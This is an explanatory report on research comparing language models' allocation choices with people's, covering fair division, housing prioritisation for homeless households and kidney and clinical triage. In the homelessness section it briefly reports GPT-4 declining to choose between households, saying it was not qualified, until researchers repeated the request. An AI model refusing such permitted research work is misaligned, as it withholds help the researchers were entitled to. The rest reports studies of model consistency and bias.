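| Object 3 | Object 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal outcomes |
| Object 1 | Object 2 | 45 and 40 | Nobody prefers the other's share |
| Object 1 | Objects 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Objects 1 and 3 | Object 2 | 80 and 40 | The largest total |

Equality is expensive here. It means throwing away object 2, and both people would be better off under any of the other divisions.

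Many people chose equal divisions that language models rarely chose. Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten division problems from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Herreiner and Puppe, and compared the models' answers with people's. In one problem, only one division gave everyone exactly the same value. People chose it 32.6% of the time, GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In another problem, which included a little money that could be used to even out the shares, 55.1% of people chose the equal division, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of the others'.

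The people in this comparison divided invented goods among invented recipients. They didn't need the goods, so the study can't show what claimants would choose.

The models' answers also depended on whether they had to work out a division or only pick one. When Hosseini and Khanna listed four or five possible divisions, GPT-4o picked the equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one problem. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose the equal division, and Gemini usually picked the one with the largest total.

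GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have had trouble finding equal divisions rather than any objection to them. In another test, the researchers told the models to minimize inequality, but GPT-4o succeeded only about 17% of the time and the others almost never did. The best models of late 2026 could solve problems this small easily, so they may well choose equality more often. Gemini's and Llama's answers are better evidence of a real difference from people, because those models passed over an equal division that was presented to them.

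### Larger problems

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with 15 objects and five people. The models had to divide the objects "fairly", with no definition of the word.

Each division received two scores. The first is its total value as a percentage of the highest possible total. The second measures how close people come to not envying each other's shares when one object is left out of the other person's share. If your share is worth 30 to you, and someone else's share is worth 60 to you without the object you most want from it, your score is 30/60, or 50%. The division's score is the lowest that anyone gets.

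| | Share of the highest total | Freedom from envy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Standard fair-division algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The algorithm shows that the models could have eliminated nearly all envy by giving up only a few percentage points of the total. They mostly didn't do this, although the researchers had asked them to be fair. The results were similar whether the prompt described people and objects, siblings dividing heirlooms, or teams dividing machines.

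Formally defining freedom from envy in the request helped somewhat. Stating the goal as a pure mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or dividing goods, helped more for GPT-4o and Gemini. Claude continued to favour the total. An agency with a particular idea of fairness should therefore spell it out rather than rely on the word "fairness".

Cookson and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, so their results show which goal the models favoured but not whether people dividing the same 15 objects would have done better. Most people would probably struggle to find an envy-free division of that many objects without help.

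### Where the results conflict

The two studies give opposite impressions of how well Claude avoids leaving people envious. Hosseini and Khanna found that 51.1% of Claude's divisions left nobody envious, compared with 43.8% of people's. In Cookson and colleagues' test, Claude scored only 36%, even though the standard was more lenient. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of answers and the second is an average score.

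The design of the tasks probably explains most of this. According to Hosseini and Khanna, the models' explanations show that they often hand out objects one at a time to whoever values each one most. This shortcut could produce both results. With three objects and three people, it tends to give each person something they like and leave nobody envious. With 15 objects and five people, it can give most of the objects to whoever assigns the highest values, which produces a high total value and a lot of envy.

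Cookson and colleagues also made the shortcut more harmful by letting some people value everything more highly than others did. The models did much better on envy in real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, where everyone's values add up to 1,000. They also divided things more evenly when there were as many objects as people. Cookson and colleagues told the models to answer without showing their reasoning and to hand out every object, whereas Hosseini and Khanna let them leave objects out.

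These models may therefore only be using an easy procedure that often maximizes total welfare, so it would be too strong to say that maximizing it is their goal.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes most models as having a utilitarian orientation, meaning they put total output ahead of equality. In the study, each of 20 models handed out question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 recipients over about 100 rounds. Shi and colleagues treated tasks as job opportunities, so a recipient with more tasks counted as better off. Their equality score is 1 if everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 0 if one recipient gets them all. Their efficiency score is the number of correct answers relative to their cost.

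| Who hands out the tasks | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule favouring whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| The 20 models | 0.42–0.64 | 34.9–69.5 |
| Rule favouring the best performers | 0.25 | 122.2 |

All 20 models allocated less equally than random choice did. If they were trying to maximize output, they did it badly, since a simple rule was far more efficient than any of them. Shi and colleagues multiply the equality and efficiency scores to get an overall score, and random choice beat 15 of the 20 models on it. Part of the reason is that some models, including GPT-5, relied too much on recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance. Continuing to choose a few highly rated recipients increases inequality without producing the output that might justify it.

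The models' behaviour also changed easily. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality, or promising rewards for equality, raised equality scores by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested.

The larger problem is that the recipients were smaller language models. A program doesn't earn a wage or lose its home when someone else gets the work, so there's little reason to give it an equal share. Shi and colleagues also didn't have people hand out the same tasks. Their results are weak evidence of how models would treat people who need jobs, and they don't show whether those people would agree with the outcome.

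All three experiments also gave the models numbers for how much each recipient valued or achieved. Aid agencies rarely have such numbers, and if a model favours the largest total, the choice of unit could decide who benefits. If the numbers measure what people would pay, as in one of IDinsight's methods, the money goes to people who can afford to pay more. If they measure how much each person's life would improve, the same model could favour the poorest, who usually gain most from extra money.

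## Tests in homelessness services

Tests with invented claimants give limited evidence of how a model would treat real people. Homelessness services in the US allow a closer test because they record who asked for housing and who got it. They also have far too little housing to give. According to *The Future of American Homeless Policy* (Willison, 2026), the US recorded its highest level of homelessness in 2024, and the federal government has since made severe cuts to the programmes that respond to it.

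### How cities ration housing

A household that asks for help usually answers a questionnaire first. More than 1,000 communities in North America have used one called the VI-SPDAT. Its version for single adults has 35 questions, including where they usually sleep, whether they have been to an emergency room or spent a night in jail, and whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless. The answers add up to a vulnerability score, where 0 to 3 is low, 4 to 7 is medium and 8 or more is high. St. Louis has also used the 25-question Risk/Medical Frailty Score (RMFS).

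Caseworkers don't have to follow the score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) gives this discretion as one reason to doubt that a model could replace them. In earlier work, three of the same researchers found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, but that these households gained more from intensive help.

Some places have replaced the questionnaire with a prediction. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a county where vacancies can house fewer than half of the people who are homeless. An algorithm there uses county records to predict whether a person who stays homeless for another year will go to an emergency room more than four times, need inpatient mental health care paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance), or go to jail. The three predictions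 produce a score from 1 to 10, which determines the person's waiting list. A worker who thinks the score is wrong can use a questionnaire instead. Neither the algorithm nor the VI-SPDAT is a language model.

### Vulnerability or outcomes

All these tools put vulnerability first, so housing goes to whoever is at greatest risk without it. The alternative is to put outcomes first and house whoever is likely to do best. For example, family A might have a 70% chance of becoming homeless again if it gets only a shelter bed and a 50% chance if it gets long-term housing, while family B's chances are 40% and 10%. Putting vulnerability first favours A because its risk is higher, while putting outcomes first favours B because housing cuts its risk by 30 points instead of 20 and leaves it with a much lower risk. Caseworkers can feel pulled both ways, since the policy is often to help the most vulnerable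 but their managers judge them by results.

Lay people are divided too. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) showed 458 online workers ten pairs of households based on St. Louis records. The workers chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing, which lasts longer than emergency shelter and comes with support. The other household would get emergency shelter. Of 179 participants who were not told what to aim for, 94 mostly put outcomes first and 67 mostly put vulnerability first.

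Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs of households to eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models saw only details such as income, disability and family size, they favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, much as people did. When they saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, each model almost always followed one principle. Seven put outcomes first, and GPT-3.5 put vulnerability first. When they saw both the details and the predictions, most moved towards the principle they had followed with predictions alone.

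Asking people to predict outcomes before they chose moved about a third of them from prioritizing by vulnerability to prioritizing by outcomes, but asking the models to do the same made little difference to their choices.

The researchers conclude that models judge these cases much as lay people do. That is a reasonable description of the answers, but it isn't reassuring. In a city with many caseworkers, a household that one of them would turn down might do better with another. A city that relied on one model would apply the same leaning to every household, and most of these models leaned the opposite way from the principle US services are supposed to follow. The prompt included the fact that providers consider need and resources, but not which household should come first, so adding that principle might solve much of the problem.

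GPT-4 at first declined to choose, on the grounds that it wasn't qualified. The researchers repeated the request until it gave an answer.

### From pairs to a ranking

A service with hundreds of applicants needs to rank all of them. For their second task, Pokharel and colleagues used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep this information private, they used two models small enough to run on their own computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

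Models are unreliable at ranking a long list at once, so the researchers had them compare two families at a time. The 698 families make 243,253 possible pairs. The researchers sampled about 40% of these pairs and used Rank Centrality to combine the answers into a ranking.

Suppose a model compares each pair of three households several times. It puts A ahead of B, A ahead of C, and B ahead of C, each in 80% of comparisons. Now imagine a counter that moves from one household to another, and is more likely to move to a household that the model often put ahead of the one it is leaving.

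| Counter is on | Jumps to A | Jumps to B | Jumps to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80% | – | 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% | – |

B and C each beat A 20% of the time, so the counter is equally likely to leave A for either of them. From B, it is four times as likely to jump to A as to C. After many jumps, it has spent 40% of its time on A, 33% on B and 27% on C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Beating a household that usually wins counts for more than beating one that usually loses. The method also works when the model has skipped many pairs.

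The researchers ran each model twice on the same households and compared the two rankings with each other and with the results of the two scoring tools. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the first and second runs.

| Rank correlation | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Llama's two runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Between DeepSeek's two runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
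| Llama and VI-SPDAT | -0.18, -0.19 | -0.07, -0.20 | -0.15, -0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |
| Llama and RMFS | -0.01, 0.12 | 0.09, -0.01 | -0.02, -0.03 |
| DeepSeek and RMFS | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.03 |

If St. Louis had used DeepSeek to rank its homeless young people, a second run would have produced an almost unrelated waiting list. DeepSeek's correlations with the VI-SPDAT are all positive, while Llama's are all negative.

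A ranking that changes between runs can't closely match any score, but this doesn't fully explain these results. Llama's rankings of single adults had a correlation of only 0.25 between runs, which still allowed a correlation of up to about 0.5 (the square root of 0.25) with a perfectly stable score. The actual correlation was -0.18, well below that limit and in the opposite direction.

The wording of the request may partly explain Llama's negative correlations with the VI-SPDAT. The models were asked which household to prioritize for transitional housing, and the researchers treated each answer as a judgment about which household was more vulnerable. A model that prioritizes by expected outcomes would tend to pick the less vulnerable household, which would produce a negative correlation. Llama's results could therefore reflect a different principle rather than a failure to recognize who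 is vulnerable.

But neither principle explains why the models gave weight to different answers each time. For families, living in a car was the most influential answer in one of Llama's runs and had very little influence in the other. Blank answers also affected the rankings. That is worrying because the questionnaires ask about things like drug use, self-harm and abuse, which people have good reasons not to discuss with a stranger.

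### Predicting who got housing

The scoring tools have known faults, including racial bias, so a model could disagree with them and still agree with experienced caseworkers. To check this, Pokharel and colleagues tested how well each ranking predicted who received intensive housing help. They measured the chance that a household that got help ranked above one that didn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

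| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RMFS | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Llama (two runs) | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| DeepSeek (two runs) | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

No method did much better than guessing for families and young people. The VI-SPDAT did best for single adults, but only 68 of them received intensive help, and its margin of error overlaps with Llama's. Llama did about as well as the RMFS. Llama's ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the VI-SPDAT's, so the two were probably right about different people.

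This is weak evidence about caseworkers' priorities, because who gets housing depends heavily on what is vacant that week. A caseworker might consider a family the most urgent case but have no flat large enough for it. The study also doesn't show how often two caseworkers would agree about the same household, so we can't tell how far the models fall short of normal human agreement.

### More consistent rankings in 2026

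The same team has since produced much more stable rankings. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) reused the St. Louis questionnaires and one of the two models, Llama-3-8B, along with small versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. In a new prompt, they asked the models which household was more vulnerable, meaning more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after getting help. They allowed ties, asked for a short reason, and set the models to vary their answers very little.

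Across these households, Kendall's tau between two runs was about 0.85 to 0.93. The 2025 study used Spearman's correlation, which usually gives higher values than tau, so the change of measure can't explain the improvement. Newer models can't explain it either, because Llama-3-8B, which both studies used, went from a Spearman correlation of 0.13 to a tau of 0.88 for families. The improvement must have come largely from the method, though the later study doesn't show which change mattered most.

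A model's ranking can be stable even if the judgments behind it contradict each other. A model might put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can satisfy all three judgments, so a household's place depends on how the ranking method breaks the circle. *Can LLMs Rank?* counts these circular triads and converts the count to a score that is 1 if there are none and 0 if there are as many as possible. For a long list, the score is close to 1 - 4r, where r is the share of triads that are circular. A model that chose at random would make a quarter of the triads circular and score about 0.

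| | Families: tau between runs | Families: circular triads | Young people: tau between runs | Young people: circular triads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.88 | 3.4% | 0.92 | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek | 0.88 | 4.6% | 0.89 | 3.7% |
| Qwen | 0.93 | 5.2% | 0.92 | 4.0% |

(The percentages of circular triads are worked out from the published scores.)

Qwen had the most stable rankings in both groups, though only by a tiny margin for young people, but its answers also contradicted each other most often. A city would therefore choose Qwen if it checked only whether the waiting list stayed the same, but Llama if it checked only for contradictions.

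A small service would also get less stable rankings than St. Louis did. If a model compares 40% of all pairs, each family is in about 279 comparisons when there are 698 families, but only about 12 when there are 30. More comparisons make the ranking more stable, but they don't reduce the share of circular triads.

All three models are small and much less capable than the best models of 2026, so the study can't show how consistent the best ones would be. It also didn't compare the new rankings with vulnerability scores or caseworkers' decisions, and a model that always ranked young men last would pass both of its tests.

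### Choosing policies in four cities

Le Coz and colleagues wrote scenarios about how much of its money a city should spend on homes, which it has to decide before choosing who gets one. They wrote 40 for each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend and Macau, plus ten tied to no city. In each, a non-profit chooses among four policies. In one, the non-profit advises Barcelona on spending an EU grant and can recommend 92 small homes made from shipping containers, permanent flats in cheaper towns nearby, rent vouchers with job coaching, or a land trust run by residents.

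The scenarios draw on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a policy by what it enables people to do and be. On this view, people without housing have lost other capabilities as well as shelter. Peer support might restore affiliation, and job training might restore what Nussbaum calls practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life. The approach doesn't assume that company or control over one's life becomes important only after all material needs are met.

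Two experts from each of three cities ranked the policies in ten scenarios about their city. All six worked in or with local non-profits. The study had no experts for Macau, so the models can't be compared with experts there. The figures below are from a January 2026 revision of the study, which replaced an earlier comparison with a single expert from South Bend.

| City | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and experts | Same first choice: the two experts | Tau: GPT-4.1 and experts | Tau: the two experts |
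|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Random choices would match 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 did better than that in every city, and in Barcelona and South Bend it agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. In Johannesburg, the experts' full rankings were closer to each other than to the model's. But each city had only ten scenarios, so the 20% agreement between experts in South Bend means that two experts agreed on two scenarios.

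In the ten scenarios not tied to a city, GPT-4.1 made the same first choice as the South Bend expert 60% of the time, the Barcelona expert 40% and the Johannesburg expert 20%. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned mostly from American writing about homelessness, but they warn that the experts may have had different philosophies. Four other models agreed more with a Johannesburg expert when the prompt told them to take the city into account.

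The kinds of policy GPT-4.1 chose are more informative than its agreement scores. The experts often chose policies that restore affiliation or practical reason, such as peer support and skills training, while GPT-4.1 more often chose protection from immediate physical danger. For people living in vehicles in South Bend, an expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms, while GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park.

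The experts may not have been right. Le Coz and colleagues ran three Barcelona scenarios through a computer simulation of people without housing, and the policies GPT-4.1 had chosen met their needs slightly better than an expert's. But the simulation was a poor test of the experts' priorities. None of the actions open to the simulated people satisfied their need for family, and a policy could change that by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a policy that reunited people with relatives would have had almost no way to score well.

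GPT-4.1 also wrote nearly all the scenarios and policies, which researchers and experts then reviewed. So the experts chose from the model's list, and might have proposed different policies if asked to write their own.

### What unhoused people said about being scored

These three studies compared models with lay people, scoring tools, caseworkers' decisions and policy experts. None asked people without housing to judge the same cases. Others can't safely answer for them, since people who don't claim welfare misjudge what claimants want even on the use of AI in welfare decisions.

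Kuo and colleagues interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, four county workers and five staff of non-profits about the county's algorithm. They explained it with short comics, one for each of eight parts of its design. Participants suggested how they would design each part, then saw what the county had done.

Some participants objected to ranking people at all, because they considered housing a right. Others accepted that a county short of housing has to set priorities, but thought the county had chosen the wrong ones. Emergency visits, psychiatric care and jail all cost public money. One formerly unhoused participant thought the algorithm favoured "people that are causing problems for others in society" over those who suffer quietly.

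Participants also doubted that records of service use show who needs help. One man had gone to hospital in severe pain and left after staff searched him three times. His absence from later records would look like good health. A county worker said, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need." A non-profit worker thought a 25-year-old woman who was newly homeless and alone on the street could be in more danger than someone who had survived there for years, yet the woman would score near the bottom.

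These criticisms apply only partly to the VI-SPDAT. Like the county's algorithm, it counts hospital visits and nights in jail, but it also includes questions about violence, abuse and exploitation, which participants thought the algorithm missed. A different weakness is that people can learn what to say. One participant said they "got in" by being "a really good test taker" on the county's questionnaire.

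If the critics are right, a model that matched a vulnerability score perfectly would repeat the score's mistakes. *Can LLMs Rank?* has a similar problem because it defines vulnerability by who will need homeless services again in two years, whereas many of the participants' examples were about who is in danger now. Even if a model predicted future need very well, the young woman could remain on the street.

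Affected people didn't agree about everything. A non-profit worker argued that a fair system must consider race, because Black people face discrimination throughout their lives. An unhoused African American participant disagreed, saying that everyone has their own battles and anything can happen to anyone. Twelve people from one county are too few to show which view is more common. County workers and service providers recruited them, so the study probably missed many of the people who avoid services, whom participants considered among the most vulnerable.

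Kuo and colleagues' participants criticized a system rather than ranking households, so their answers can't be used to score a model. But Kube and colleagues' ten pairs are public, and researchers could ask people who have lived in shelters to judge them. They would need to vary how they present the cases, since Lukk's results suggest that a model's biases can change with the format. They would also have to decide in advance how to handle refusals. One unhoused participant asked the county what more it needed to hear to accept that they were important enough to live somewhere, and someone who feels that way may be unwilling to say which of two families should go without a home.

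## Tests in medicine

Hospitals, like homelessness services, can't give everyone what they need. Researchers have compared models' medical priorities with those of the public and doctors in some detail, but they have rarely asked patients, who live with the illness.

### The public: which patient gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose which of two patients should get a single kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The human answers used for comparison come from three earlier studies of the general public.

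The first test used 14 pairs of patients who needed a kidney and differed in age, drinks per day before diagnosis, or number of dependent children. Models generally agreed with most people in favouring the younger patient and the lighter drinker, but they were less consistent about children. Most people favoured the patient with more children, as did GPT-4o when nothing else differed, but Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the patient with fewer.

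Claude may just have been choosing the patient listed first. In all three pairs that differed only in how many children the patients had, the prompt listed the patient with fewer children first. Swapping the order changed Claude's preferred patient in about 5 of the 14 pairs.

In the second test, models compared eight patients who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. One pair was a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who had one a month, both otherwise healthy. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) put all 28 possible pairs to 289 people and gave each patient a score. The chance that someone picks one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. In the example pair, the younger patient scores 0.103 and the older 0.070,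 so the chance of choosing the younger is 60%.

| Who decides | How often the 30-year-old heavy drinker gets the kidney |
|---|---|
| People | About 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Always |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | Never |

A rank correlation would hide this disagreement. The Spearman correlation between each model and people, calculated from the published orderings of all eight patients, is at least 0.88 because all the orderings have the same patients first and last.

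The models' choices also depended on whether they could see their earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to put light drinking ahead of youth when they answered all the questions in one conversation, but they put youth first when each question came in a separate conversation. In separate conversations, when Llama had to choose between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, it chose whichever patient was labeled "A". A hospital that asked about one pair at a time could therefore get different priorities from those in the table.

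The third test used pairs of patients known to divide people, with answers from 150 respondents. In several pairs, most models favoured the patient most people had turned down. Models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to time spent waiting and to obesity. People were also more willing to let children or light drinking make up for a record of serious crime. Someone who has spent years on dialysis might give waiting time even more weight, but the study has no separate answers from such patients.

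### Leaving it to a coin

People often decline to choose when given the option. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let 62 Americans answer "flip a coin" to questions like those in the first test. They chose it in 275 of 930 answers (about 30%). When Dickerson and colleagues gave the nine models the same option, the models hardly ever took it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference.

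People who flip a coin between two patients may still think one has a stronger claim. For one of McElfresh and colleagues' pairs, 35 of 62 people flipped the coin, but in a second group that had to choose, 54 of 60 picked the same patient. Many of the people who flipped probably leaned towards that patient too, but didn't want to act on a slight difference. Forced choices, like those Mazeika and colleagues used to compare lives in different countries, can make such a leaning look like a firm priority.

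Models were also more uniform than people when forced to choose. Across the 14 pairs, people picked the less popular patient in 17% of answers, while the models with reported figures did so in 0.2% to 6%. Comparing many people with one model answering repeatedly is slightly unfair, since a single person would also be fairly consistent. But a hospital that relied on one model would get only one opinion.

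Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on 3,960 choices by 132 people and had them predict those people's other choices. When flipping a coin was not an option, the best model improved from 58% correct to 77%, about the same as a decision tree (78%), a simple program that sorts cases with a series of questions. When it was an option, the trained models began to flip the coin, as people often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient.

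### Blame without consequences

Hosseini and colleagues used kidney transplant cases in which one patient has a harmful habit. They asked about responsibility for the habit, the illness and missing out on the transplant, and used a related set of cases to ask who should get the kidney. Models judged responsibility as people did but chose recipients differently, which the researchers call a judgment-consequence gap.

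In the human study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Models did so in 9.4% of answers when they reasoned first and in 24.7% when they didn't, and mostly chose at random instead. The model averages cover 19 set-ups, because the researchers ran seven of the 12 models both with and without reasoning.

The models' other answers suggest that they weren't simply avoiding a decision. On a scale of unfairness from 1 to 7, they rated deciding by the patient's habit at 5.6, while people rated it at 3.9. In their written reasoning, models that rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random mostly acknowledged this responsibility but set it aside to treat patients equally. Such reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the ratings.

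Not every model behaved this way. Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit and never chose at random, whereas 29% of people did. GPT-5.4 mini's choices were closest to people's overall, but it gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

Whether the patient could have known the risks also affected models' choices much more than people's. When the patient knew the risks, models that didn't reason first gave the kidney to the other patient 37.4% of the time. When neither the patient nor most of their community had easy access to the information, this fell to 12.6%, while people's answers hardly changed. Models would therefore be more lenient than the public towards patients from communities with poor access to health information.

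All three researchers also worked on *Who Gets the Kidney?*, where models almost never flipped a coin. Hosseini and colleagues offered "flip a coin" in their own cases to check whether the wording explained the difference, and the models still mostly chose at random. The researchers think the difference comes from the cases themselves. The newer cases state that the habit makes no medical difference, so blame is the only reason left to act on it. The earlier prompt stated only that the operation almost always succeeds, which left open the possibility that a heavy drinker would do worse in later years. The earlier results on drinking are therefore weak evidence about blame.

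Kidney patients would have reason to disagree about which rule is better. If a hospital always followed the majority of the public, the patient with the habit would never get the kidney. If it chose at random, as most models did, each patient would have a 50% chance.

### Doctors: 50 dilemmas

A model could disagree with the public but agree with doctors. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 25 US doctors and 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each dilemma describes a patient and offers two reasonable recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital involuntarily or discharging them. A language model drafted the dilemmas, and doctors rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

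The researchers estimated how much weight each decision-maker gives to four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). They marked each recommendation as promoting a value (+1), violating it (-1) or neither (0), then found the four weights that best explained the choices. Their formula multiplies each value's weight by the difference between the two recommendations' marks for that value, then adds the four results to get the log-odds of choosing the first recommendation.

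For example, suppose a doctor's weights are 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for each of the others, and one recommendation promotes only autonomy while the other promotes only beneficence. The log-odds of choosing the autonomy recommendation are 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3, so the doctor would choose it about 57% of the time.

The researchers convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%, which makes a modest leaning look strong. This doctor's share for autonomy is 51%, compared with 16% for each other value.

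Four models, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the doctors as a group. If the other three values split the remainder equally, the doctors would choose autonomy over one of them in about 56% of simple cases like the one above, and the model with the lowest share would do so in about 39%. This difference in choices is real, but much smaller than the difference in shares.

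The other eight models were no further from the group's profile than 95% of doctors were. This test is fairly easy to pass because some of the variation between doctors is probably noise, which widens the range that counts as passing. Each doctor's profile rests on only 50 answers, and for 14 of the 25 doctors the researchers couldn't rule out that all four values had equal weight.

The results also depend on how the researchers marked the recommendations. When other doctors marked them again, the ranking of models by closeness to the doctors stayed much the same (Kendall's tau of 0.79), but only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value and only 2 kept all four values in the same order. So the study is better evidence of which models differ from these doctors than of what any one model values most. These doctors were unpaid volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and may not represent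 US doctors.

Recommendations on the same case varied far more among doctors than across a single model's repeated answers. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70% of the doctors. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and it was no less consistent on cases that divided doctors. Models usually discussed values on both sides before making a recommendation, so a patient who read the explanation would learn that there was a dilemma, but not that a doctor might well have advised the opposite.

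### Patients: the missing comparison

It is hard to find a study in which a model and patients rank the same symptoms, treatment outcomes or research questions. Studies more often compare models with doctors. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares models' rankings of preventive services with doctors' rankings and calculates how many years of life the chosen services would add. Neither measure shows whether patients want those services most.

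The comparison would be feasible, because researchers already collect patients' rankings. *A comparison of approaches to incorporate patient-selected and patient-ranked outcomes* (2025) describes clinical trials in which each patient ranks the outcomes of treatment by importance, and the analysis uses those rankings when comparing patients who had different treatments. Researchers have proposed this for ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people. One patient might care most about speaking, and another about walking. A model could rank the same outcomes for each patient from a short description of that patient, and researchers could check whether the model's ranking was closer to the patient's own than another patient's ranking was.

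According to *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers have also studied how kidney patients think kidneys should be allocated, but the paper's own interviews were with the general public. Giving patients and models the same cases would show whether patients share the models' reluctance to penalize people for bad habits.

### What 614,464 messages can show

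AI can also help find out what patients care about without ranking anything itself. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centered Research Through Artificial Intelligence to Identify Priorities in Cancer Care*, analysed 614,464 messages that 25,549 people with breast or skin cancer had sent to their doctors through Stanford's health system. One program grouped the messages by topic and picked out key words. GPT-4o then described the five main concerns for each cancer and suggested three research topics per concern, 30 in all.

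For breast cancer, the five concerns were skin problems (such as rashes), urinary problems, dental problems, genetic testing and the liver. Dental care shows what the method can add, since people don't usually think of it as part of cancer treatment. The oncologists who judged the topic of coordinating dental and cancer care also scored it better than average.

But these are the topics that patients write to their doctors about, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. Someone may ask their doctor about a rash because it can be answered by message, but discuss their fear of dying with their family. The researchers also left out administrative matters, including billing, scheduling and medical leave, so the list couldn't show whether many patients worried most about paying for treatment. Only 1% of the patients were Black, and people who never wrote to a doctor had no influence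 on the list.

Three oncologists and three dermatologists, all of whom co-wrote the study, then scored the research topics from 1 (exceptional) to 5 (poor) for meaningfulness and novelty. No patients took part in the scoring. Kim and colleagues describe 11 of the 30 topics as highly meaningful and novel, but this only means that they scored better than average on both measures. One of the 11 scored 3 for meaningfulness, the middle of the scale. The researchers consider it essential to find out what patients think of the topics.

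### Whether doctors can stand in for patients

A model that agrees with doctors, like one that agrees with the public, may still disagree with patients. If the model's ranking has a correlation of a with the doctors' ranking, and the doctors' ranking has a correlation of b with the patients', then the correlation between the model's ranking and the patients' could be as low as ab - √((1 - a²)(1 - b²)). It is guaranteed to be positive only if a² + b² is more than 1. If a and b are equal, both must be at least about 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of 0.5 or more.

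Few tests of models report b, and the gap between doctors' and disabled people's views of life with a disability suggests that b isn't always so high. Doctors also disagree with each other too much for one doctor's view to be a reliable guide to another's, let alone to a patient's.

Kim and colleagues' study offers a weaker hint. The three oncologists fully agreed that GPT-4o's summaries represented their patients' concerns, but they gave the resulting breast cancer topics an average of only 3 for meaningfulness. Doctors may recognize what worries patients without thinking it should be a research priority. But nobody scored the concerns themselves, so the scores could also mean that GPT-4o suggested mediocre studies about important concerns.

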